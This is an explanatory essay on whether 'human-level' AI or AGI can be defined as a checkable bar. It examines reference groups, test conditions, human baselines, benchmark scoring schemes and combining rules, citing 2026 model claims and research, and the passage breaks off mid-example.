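# Human-level competence as a measurable bar for AI, and whether a consistency threshold can replace AGI as a target

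## What a human-level bar is and why people want one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies are pursuing it, and lawmakers, investors and journalists use the term, but they have no agreed way of telling whether a system has reached it. A human-level bar is an attempt to provide one. Setting the bar involves choosing a group of humans, a set of tasks and the test conditions, then stating which result counts as performing as well as those humans, so that a system either passes or fails.

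People want a bar mostly for practical reasons. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), argues that the lack of a clear measure leads people to underestimate or overhype current systems and makes it harder for policymakers to write good rules. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, noted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* in 2024 that some government policies already refer to AGI, so the choice of definition could change how those policies apply. Companies have also begun to use the word with their shareholders. The Motley Fool, an investment site, found 29 companies with AGI-related language in their US securities filings between January 2023 and mid-October 2026, 21 of which had started after June 2025 (Caporal, *Big companies are starting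 to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*).

Contracts need a bar too. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, a detail that Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* cites from The Information. An accountant could check that, but it is a strange measure of intelligence. A mediocre system might meet it through strong sales, and a brilliant system would miss it if its makers gave it away.

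### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, as Burnell and colleagues recount, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same term in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing and that he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The book defined AGI, without mentioning humans, as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The two founding definitions therefore differ on whether to measure AGI against human ability. Goertzel still thinks human ability is a poor measure, and told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

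The researchers who took up the term "AGI" were reacting against a narrowing of their field. By the late 1990s, its famous successes were systems such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Mitchell describes "AGI" as an effort to return to the original aim of broadly capable machines. But Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a put-down of anyone with more limited goals.

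The meaning of AGI then changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposal, the "coffee test", would require a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with physical objects, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks until the term meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, a system far beyond any human. He separates generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word) were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived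 years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading.

Better data will not resolve this kind of disagreement, because the two men could accept every published test score and still differ. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

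### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also spoke of the start of an "AGI era". Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived."

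Huang gave no definition. He was also not a neutral judge, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes these interests and rightly adds that they do not make the claim false. But they are a good reason to want a test that someone else can run.

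Accounts differ on whether Brockman specified a definition of AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, whereas The Next Web credits Brockman with using OpenAI's own definition, systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's definition also has more than one wording. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the company's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could plausibly satisfy one wording and fail the other. Neither wording comes with a list of tasks, a named group of humans or a pass mark, so the AGI Society is right on the main point, that nobody could have checked the claim. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, and in Stratechery's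 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He and his colleagues had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it never came.

The AGI Society, which is connected with a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to do the checking itself by gathering tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and comparing each with the available evidence on Astra. The tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, the coffee test, and a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. Marcus and Brundage would count success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Astra had plenty of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks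 scored so that testers can compare systems. OpenAI reported 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one of automating business workflows. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model.

Other evidence was thin. The society's only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The society also did not credit Astra with a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous open problem on the flow of fluids, because a different OpenAI model had produced it. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra has reached AGI. The article rightly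 warns against treating a missing test as a failed one.

Forrester, a consultancy, looked at the same model and reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts judged Astra on learning, collaboration and tool-building. They conceded that its learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable, but still classed it as an early form of AGI that needs close supervision. They also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped develop one published definition, they wrote, and then argued from the ten tasks of his bet, several of which look to them more like superintelligence. The criticism has some merit, but it applies equally to enthusiasts. If nobody writes the bar down beforehand, either side can adjust it to suit its view after seeing the results.

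In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested a newer model against an explicit definition of AGI, which Huang had not given. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most of the intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. He then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several hard jobs, including turning a tiny keyboard into a games console and writing an original research paper. He concluded that the model "almost" met his definition. The keyboard games worked the first time. The paper was clever, but it ran to 182 pages because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing.

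### Capability and reliability

In one test, Mollick asked a model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model was working as an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped the test early and settled for a demonstration because he worried that the business would take people's money and give them something poor in return. He wrote that if AGI means an AI that consistently runs a business by itself, "we are likely not there yet".

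He had seen evidence of capability, which is what a system can do in at least some attempts, but not of reliability, which is how dependably it performs. Suppose a small firm has had two bookkeepers. In some months the first closed the accounts perfectly, and faster than anyone the owner had ever employed. In other months he entered an invoice twice, or got confused when the bank changed the layout of its statements, and he was equally confident either way. The second was slower, but she got the accounts right nearly every month and could handle the new statements. She also marked any entry she was unsure of, so her rare mistakes were small and easy to find. Both could do the job, but only the second was reliable enough for the owner to go on holiday while she did it.

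A reliable system gets the same result on repeated attempts (consistency), keeps working when conditions change, fails in predictable ways, and does little harm when it fails. Consistency is the easiest of these to quantify, and AI systems struggle with it. Burnell and colleagues note that a system given the same task several times can produce very different results, especially on complex tasks with many steps.

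How much consistency matters depends on the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. They had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A group of independent mathematicians soon confirmed with several checking programs that the steps were valid, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. For a result like this, one success is enough, even after a thousand failures, because the checker rejects the failed attempts and they waste only time and computing power. A business serving customers has no such checker, and each failure affects someone. A test that records only a system's best attempt would therefore give a mathematician most of the information he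 needs, but a business owner would learn little from it.

### What a bar has to fix

Anyone who wants a bar that a system can pass or fail has to settle at least six things:

- The reference group: which humans the system has to match, for instance typical adults, working professionals or the best in the world.
- The tasks: which ones, how many, and how they relate to the work that people care about.
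- The conditions: how much time, which tools and what instructions each side gets.
- The scoring rule: what counts as a success, and who or what decides.
- The required success rate: how often the system has to succeed, and whether one good attempt at a task is enough.
- The tester: who runs the test, and whether that person gains from the result.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, a company that sells AI for legal work, who praised OpenAI's Astra at its launch for "approaching legal work the way a discerning lawyer does". That may well be a fair impression. To test it, suppose a law firm gives an AI system 100 briefs for ordinary supply contracts. Lawyers in their second year of practice get the same briefs, templates and time. A senior lawyer, who does not know which drafts came from whom, accepts a draft if it could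 go to the client without correction. The second-year lawyers produce 80 acceptable drafts, so the firm sets the bar at 80. The system produces 86 and passes.

If the reference group were instead partners with twenty years in the field, who manage 95, the same system with the same 86 drafts would fail. It could also fail if the bar stayed at 80 and the firm changed only the required success rate. For example, the firm could have the system draft each contract three times and count a brief only if all three drafts were acceptable. If the system managed that on 70 briefs, it would fail, although its drafting would be no worse. These numbers are invented, but with real ones the firm would still have to choose a reference group and a success rate, and no fact about the system would determine either choice.

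The list also makes it easier to see what existing definitions lack. Scientific American pointed out that Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a 2023 proposal that grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman", did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure human performance. Mollick's definition is more specific about the humans and the kind of work, but it has no required success rate, and he set the tasks and did much of the judging himself. Huang's post specified none of the six items on the list.

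The first question is whether anyone can make all six choices in a way that people with different hopes for AI would accept before they see the results. The second is whether, if the trouble with AGI is that nobody can say when it has arrived, a consistency threshold could replace it as a target. Such a threshold would set a minimum rate of repeated success on stated tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for more consistency from AI systems, but to replace AGI, a threshold would have to be at least as useful as the vaguer term is now for guiding research, warning governments and settling contracts.

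## Which humans, and under what conditions

Most definitions of AGI compare a system with "humans" without specifying which ones. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the wordings used by large companies. Microsoft describes AI that matches human performance at all tasks, Google describes AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's Charter refers to economically valuable work. In each case, the comparison could be with the best human at a given task, a person picked at random, an average over everybody, or many people working together. These readings set very different standards, since a system might write better sonnets than a random adult but worse ones than any published poet.

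If a definition of AGI doesn't specify which humans the AI must match, someone claiming to have met it can quietly pick a group that is easy to beat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions of AGI by how well an outsider could use them to settle a dispute, and it gives this kind a low mark for that reason.

### Four reference groups

Nearly all the definitions in use rely on one of these:

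- The typical adult: the median score in a representative sample of adults, whatever they do for a living.
- The typical professional: the median score among people who do that kind of work for pay.
- The top expert: the best person in the field, or someone from a stated top fraction of it.
- The pool: a combined result from many people, such as the best answer any of them gives to each question, or the average of their estimates.

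Google DeepMind's framework defines the typical adult most carefully. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. They want the sample to capture the range of human ability, but they restrict it to educated adults because they also want to predict how systems will do in real situations, which mostly require knowledge that people gain by adulthood and through schooling. For each of ten mental faculties, they would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outscores. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of these people, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone. They prefer the 99th percentile to the single best score because a maximum's margin of error is hard to estimate.

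*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines its "human-competitive" tier of AI inconsistently. In the main text, the bar is doing a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional, but in the table it is "average human level", which is much lower for tasks like drafting a contract or reading a scan. The slip is easy to make, and it shows how imprecise the word "human" is even when a writer is trying to be exact.

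A far more demanding professional bar comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
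- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The definition also fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the bar will not rise as professionals get better with the help of AI. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Readers who see only "experts expect AGI in 2050" could easily think the forecast was for a much less capable system.

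Even this definition does not make clear whether the system has to outperform a professional who is in the top tenth overall, or the top tenth at each task separately. These standards differ because an accountant in the top tenth of her profession is probably not in the top tenth at everything she does. A footnote to the survey also summarises the milestone differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 95th percentile would meet the longer definition but fall short of top human performance.

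A bar set at top-expert level across a wide range of tasks measures AI against the pooled abilities of many people, because the best tax lawyer and the best chemist are different people. Keep the Future Human describes "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, and says that no human has this kind of intelligence. The comparison is to the ten most competent people the reader knows of, combined into a single person who also speaks 100 languages.

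### How conditions move a human baseline

The human baseline is a group's measured performance on the tasks in question. Even for a well-chosen group, it depends on the conditions under which people take the test.

Comparisons between AI and people depend partly on how much time each is given. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares AI scores with official results from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The contestants had five hours for three tasks, whereas the AI gave one response per run. Even when both sides have the same number of hours, the length of the contest can affect which does better. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on programming contests and found that they typically did better in short contests than in long ones. A model can write and test many solutions in the time a person needs for a few,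 but in long contests people developed more sophisticated solutions that the models of 2025 struggled to match.

Rules about tools vary even more. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, so its baseline measures people working with AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in experimental research, gave its human experts an AI coder but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AwarenessBench* (2026) allowed pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. All three appeared between September and November 2026, and each defines human performance differently.

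Preparation can matter as much as tools. *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it before seeing the full task. *SciPredict* (2026), in which experts predict the results of scientific experiments, has a better design for measuring the effect of preparation. Its participants and the models answered the same questions twice, the second time with background material that the researchers had compiled, so the researchers can compare each person's two scores.

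The human baseline also depends on how hard participants try. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 to participants whose answers passed its quality checks, for a test that could last up to five hours. That is $14 an hour for someone who took the full time, which may be decent money for the high-school students in the sample but is poor pay for its IT engineers. A participant who rushes because the fee is small lowers the baseline that the AI has to meet.

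Which attempts are counted can decide the result. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task. *AppSci-Bench* had two people attempt each task and compared each of them with the average of three successful AI runs. The AI scored below the stronger person on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. It would therefore fail most tasks if it had to beat the better human, but do a good deal better if beating either one were enough. Leaving the AI's unsuccessful runs out of the average also inflates its score.

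*Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 human attempts to measure how long tasks take people, and based its human times on the 495 (67.5%) that succeeded. That is sensible for timing a task, but the resulting human baseline represents only people who got the answer right. Sometimes nobody measures human performance at all. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives humans 100% on a set of office tasks and on household tasks for robots, on the grounds that people do such things routinely. The 100% is doubtful for office tasks, since people make mistakes even in routine work.

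Burnell and colleagues want humans and machines to get the same instructions, response format and tools. This is a good default, but equal treatment can still be unfair. Their example is a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures searching, and if it can't, the test leaves out a tool the system would normally have. They conclude that people should at least get whatever tools the system gets. But a person with a search engine still has to read the pages at human speed, and a calculator is more useful to a person who is slow at arithmetic.

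An alternative is to equalise cost, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition roughly does. People can then spend days on a task while the system writes a thousand drafts, provided neither goes over budget. The drawback is that AI keeps getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs 20 times as much as human labour would come under the institute's limit within a year without becoming more skilled. For most purposes, it is probably better to test people and AI under the conditions in which each would actually work, and to publish how those conditions differ.

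### The review of 115 baselines

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research in measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons, although researchers often claim "super-human" performance based on such comparisons.

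*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, names the main faults from that review. Samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and studies gave no margin of error for the human score. These faults make each other worse. Suppose 12 people average 60% on a test, with a typical spread of 15 points between them. The margin of error on that average is nearly ten points either way, so a system that scores 65% is not clearly better than the human average. But if a paper reports only "human: 60%, AI: 65%", most readers will still think the system did better.

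Documentation has since improved in places. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Developers must also report any differences from the AI's test, or explain why they have no human baseline. Several benchmark papers from 2026 include much of this information voluntarily. *SciPredict* matched each human participant to questions in their own subfield and reports that 74.4% of them held doctorates. *AppSci-Bench* used the same procedure to score people and AI systems.

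Sample size has improved much less. *AppSci-Bench* had two people per task, *TasteVal* had 24 experts in total and at least two per task, and *AwarenessBench* had three groups of 12. *Think Fast* recruited through its researchers' professional networks, the convenience sampling that the review criticised, and its 31 participation records may count the same person more than once. These few benchmarks are no substitute for a second review, but they are among the more careful ones, and *AppSci-Bench* notes that tests of AI agents rarely have any human baseline. Good experts are expensive, so I don't expect the number per task to rise from two to twenty soon.

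### Three hard cases

On a task that most adults never learned, such as reading Sanskrit, the typical adult scores zero, so a system that recognises a few words is already above human level. The education requirement in DeepMind's sample does not help, because hardly anyone learns Sanskrit in high school.

Romero and colleagues avoid this problem by placing every task on a scale based on how few people can do it. If a fraction *p* of the world's population could do a task, its level is −log_B(*p*), where B is the base. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. The system then gets a level for each ability, so nobody has to decide whether it is "human-level".

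*p* is hard to find because nobody has tested a fair sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues had language models estimate it from the results of people who did take a test, adjusting for age, schooling and other factors. To check the method, they had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning questions, the predictions were typically off by only 3 or 4 percentage points. On international school tests in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16, and the adjustment did more harm than good, since the predictions tracked the true results less closely (a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroup's unadjusted results did (about 0.83). For now, it is safer to compare a system with people who have learned the task, or with adults after a stated period of training, although estimating *p* this way is an attractive idea.

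A task that no human can do is simpler. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, marks human performance as not applicable in such cases, which seems right. Sensing distance with laser pulses is useful in a self-driving car, but no human can do it, so testers can base the pass mark on what the car needs instead. For an unsolved problem in mathematics, the pass mark can be a correct proof.

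The hardest case is a system that is better than any individual but worse than a team, which is a practical problem in forecasting. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies define "superforecaster level" as the combined predictions of several expert forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a combination of the best AI systems with groups of about ten experts on around 100 questions. A system that beats each of the ten experts but loses to their average passes a bar set by the top expert and fails one set by the group. It is the better choice for someone who would otherwise ask a single forecaster, but not for a government that can convene the panel. The fair comparison also depends on whether the system is one run of a model or an average of many, since one run should be compared with one person.

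Definitions of AGI also differ on this gap. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term superintelligence for systems more capable than large organisations of humans. Keep the Future Human requires something close to that for full AGI, namely the combined ability of many top experts. Two people could therefore agree on what a system can do and still disagree on whether it falls short of AGI or has nearly gone past it.

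### Whether "human-level" means anything

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more radical objection, that "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning and is a sociological comparison rather than a definition. He argues that people differ enormously in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no standard set of tasks on which to average them. Even if somebody chose a representative human, that human would not be general in any formal sense, because people are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at long sums that are trivial for a machine.

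In his formal version, a claim of AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up (the task distribution), a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The system's score is its expected performance on a task drawn from that distribution:

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on the mix of tasks it is tested on, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of contract drafts and 40% of client interviews, while a typical lawyer succeeds on 70% of each. If drafting makes up 80% of the work, the system averages 80%, which is better than the lawyer. If the work is split evenly, the system averages 65%, which is worse. They perform equally well when drafting makes up 60% of the work.

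Majumdar goes further and argues that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can invalidate a system's claim to AGI, because of "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which its performance drops sharply. This is less of a problem for a bar with a pass mark, because replacing 2% of the tasks can move the average success rate by at most two percentage points, so only a system close to the pass mark could fail as a result. Changing every task slightly could have a much larger effect, since performance could drop sharply on each one.

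The best reply to the main objection is in Majumdar's own abstract, where he calls absolute claims of AGI "not false but undefined without explicit formal indexing". Once a tester supplies the index, as the law firm did with its supply contracts and second-year lawyers, the claim is defined and others can check it. Romero and colleagues add that scientific units also began as agreements about convenient reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water for temperature. By analogy, a tester can measure competence against an agreed reference point without a theory of general problem-solving.

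I think the reply succeeds, but it supports only the claim "human-level at these tasks, compared with these people", not the unqualified "human-level". Somebody also still has to choose the tasks and the people. If the company making the claim chooses them, it can state the index explicitly and still rig it.

### Bars that no individual could pass

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at UC San Diego (2026) argue instead that people set the bar absurdly high. As Erika Johnson reports in an article for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every subject, because we credit humans with general intelligence even though no individual has either. They consider three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads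 and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They think current language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough for general intelligence.

Critics have attacked the step from there to AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, since benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions. The first objection seems stronger to me, because people who worry about AGI or invest in it mostly care how such a system would affect jobs, science and security, and its resemblance to an individual person does not settle that question.

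Whether a bar is too high depends on its purpose. Chen and colleagues are right that a bar every human fails is a bad test of whether a system has general intelligence in the sense that people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's bar suits a different question, whether AI could take over non-physical work across the economy. An employer can hire different people to run her legal and accounts departments, so it doesn't matter to her that nobody could run both. A government watching for danger needs a different bar, because if it waited for a system to beat the top tenth of every occupation, it could miss one that had reached that level only in virology and hacking.

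The four also object that industry demands perfect reliability of AI, which nobody demands of individual people. This is partly fair, since human experts make mistakes, but a system can match people on average and still fail far more often. In *ALE-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, had a contest rating in the top 11.8% of human competitors. It produced outstanding results on 5.0% of problems, slightly more than the 4.0% for people with similar ratings. But it reached a decent standard on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for those people. A fair demand for consistency would start from how consistent people are. The baselines in *AppSci-Bench* and *TasteVal* don't measure this, because they compare different people on a task and do not have the same person repeat it.

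## How many kinds of task, and how to combine the scores

A system that drafts supply contracts as well as a second-year lawyer is human-level at one task. To call it human-level in general, we need a list of the abilities that count and a rule for combining the scores. Either choice can change whether a system passes. A system that drafts and researches better than most lawyers but can't remember its clients from one day to the next would do well if its scores are averaged, but badly if it has to be adequate at everything.

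### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, treats performance and breadth as separate questions. The levels of performance are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

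The proposal is clear enough about percentiles but less precise about breadth. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd criticises the proposal's requirement of "a wide range" of tasks as vague. A system competent at 80 kinds of task and hopeless at 20 might or might not meet it.

People still use the terms without the percentiles that defined them. Forrester classed GPT-6 Astra as "competent" AGI, according to Diario TI, but none of its three criteria compared the model with the median skilled adult.

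### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests rely. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many different mental tests and sorted the results into broad and narrow abilities using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which results rise and fall together.

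Hendrycks and colleagues settled on ten broad abilities worth 10 points each. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
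| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Many of the points GPT-5 still missed were for things most people find easy. It got no credit for keeping a rhythm, recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day, or drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

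One advantage of borrowing the list is that psychologists drew it up long before anyone was arguing about AGI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a company can't drop the abilities its system lacks without openly revising the definition. But the theory doesn't cover how to adapt the tests to machines or weight them, so those choices are newer and easier to dispute.

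Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the theory's list of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination, in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined storage and retrieval in this way and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61% rather than 57%. This small difference comes entirely from counting the two kinds of memory separately.

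The definition also describes tasks and gives examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and it leaves people to grade systems with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exam. But two careful graders could arrive at different totals, so a contract that relied on the score would have to name the grader.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

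Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework also has ten parts, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

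The two lists give some abilities very different weights. In *A Definition of AGI*, planning is worth one point out of 100 and mathematics is worth ten. Burnell and colleagues make planning a main component of one of their ten faculties and put knowledge of mathematics under memory, alongside law and history. They leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware, though they want testers to measure it separately.

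They also present a system's ten percentiles side by side as a cognitive profile instead of adding them up. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, partly because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

Publishing a profile doesn't settle how to combine the scores, because anyone using it to make a decision still has to choose which profiles pass. One natural pass mark is the human median on all ten faculties, but this is far more demanding than the level of an ordinary person. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would pass. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians matches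 at least half the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the people who make up that half differ from one faculty to another.

The two papers also differ on what counts as having an ability. Today's models lack lasting memory but can take in very long documents, so developers often make up for the lack by feeding a model its whole history again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and say the same of using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. They argue that these workarounds hide the weakness, use a lot of computing power, and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools and judge it by what it achieves, however it does so. A model with an excellent built-in tool for storing and retrieving information could therefore score close to zero for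 memory under Hendrycks's scheme but score well under Burnell's.

The difference in scores can be large. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that let it keep notes of its own choosing. Diario TI explains that the set-up that produced 99.9% also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. DeepMind's approach is better for someone deciding whether to use a system, because they will use the tools too. For someone trying to work out what researchers have yet to solve, it helps to know that the memory is in the software around the model.

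### Scores for 2026 models

No 2026 model seems to have a published score under either scheme. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, took its machine scores from their paper. The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of how close AI is to AGI now.

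Other tests give a partial picture of newer models. *GIM* (2026) rated models in seven cognitive categories and found their scores mostly even, with strong models doing well in nearly every category. GPT 5.4 Pro's scores were especially even, while Claude 4.7 Opus and Muse Spark did slightly better in some categories than in others. But each question draws on several abilities and counts towards only one category, which would tend to reduce the differences between categories. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, found more variation. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led overall, but no model was best in every creative domain.

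Comparing models over time is difficult because developers keep changing the tests they report. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Older models had no scores on tests created later, and developers of newer models had stopped reporting the older tests. Only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks. Anyone who averages the available scores may be comparing one model's results in school arithmetic with another's in graduate-level science.

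### What the combining rule does

Suppose testers score three systems out of 100 on each of ten abilities. The first is even, with 90 on everything. The second is amnesiac, with 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory. The third is forgetful, with 100 on nine abilities and 10 on memory.

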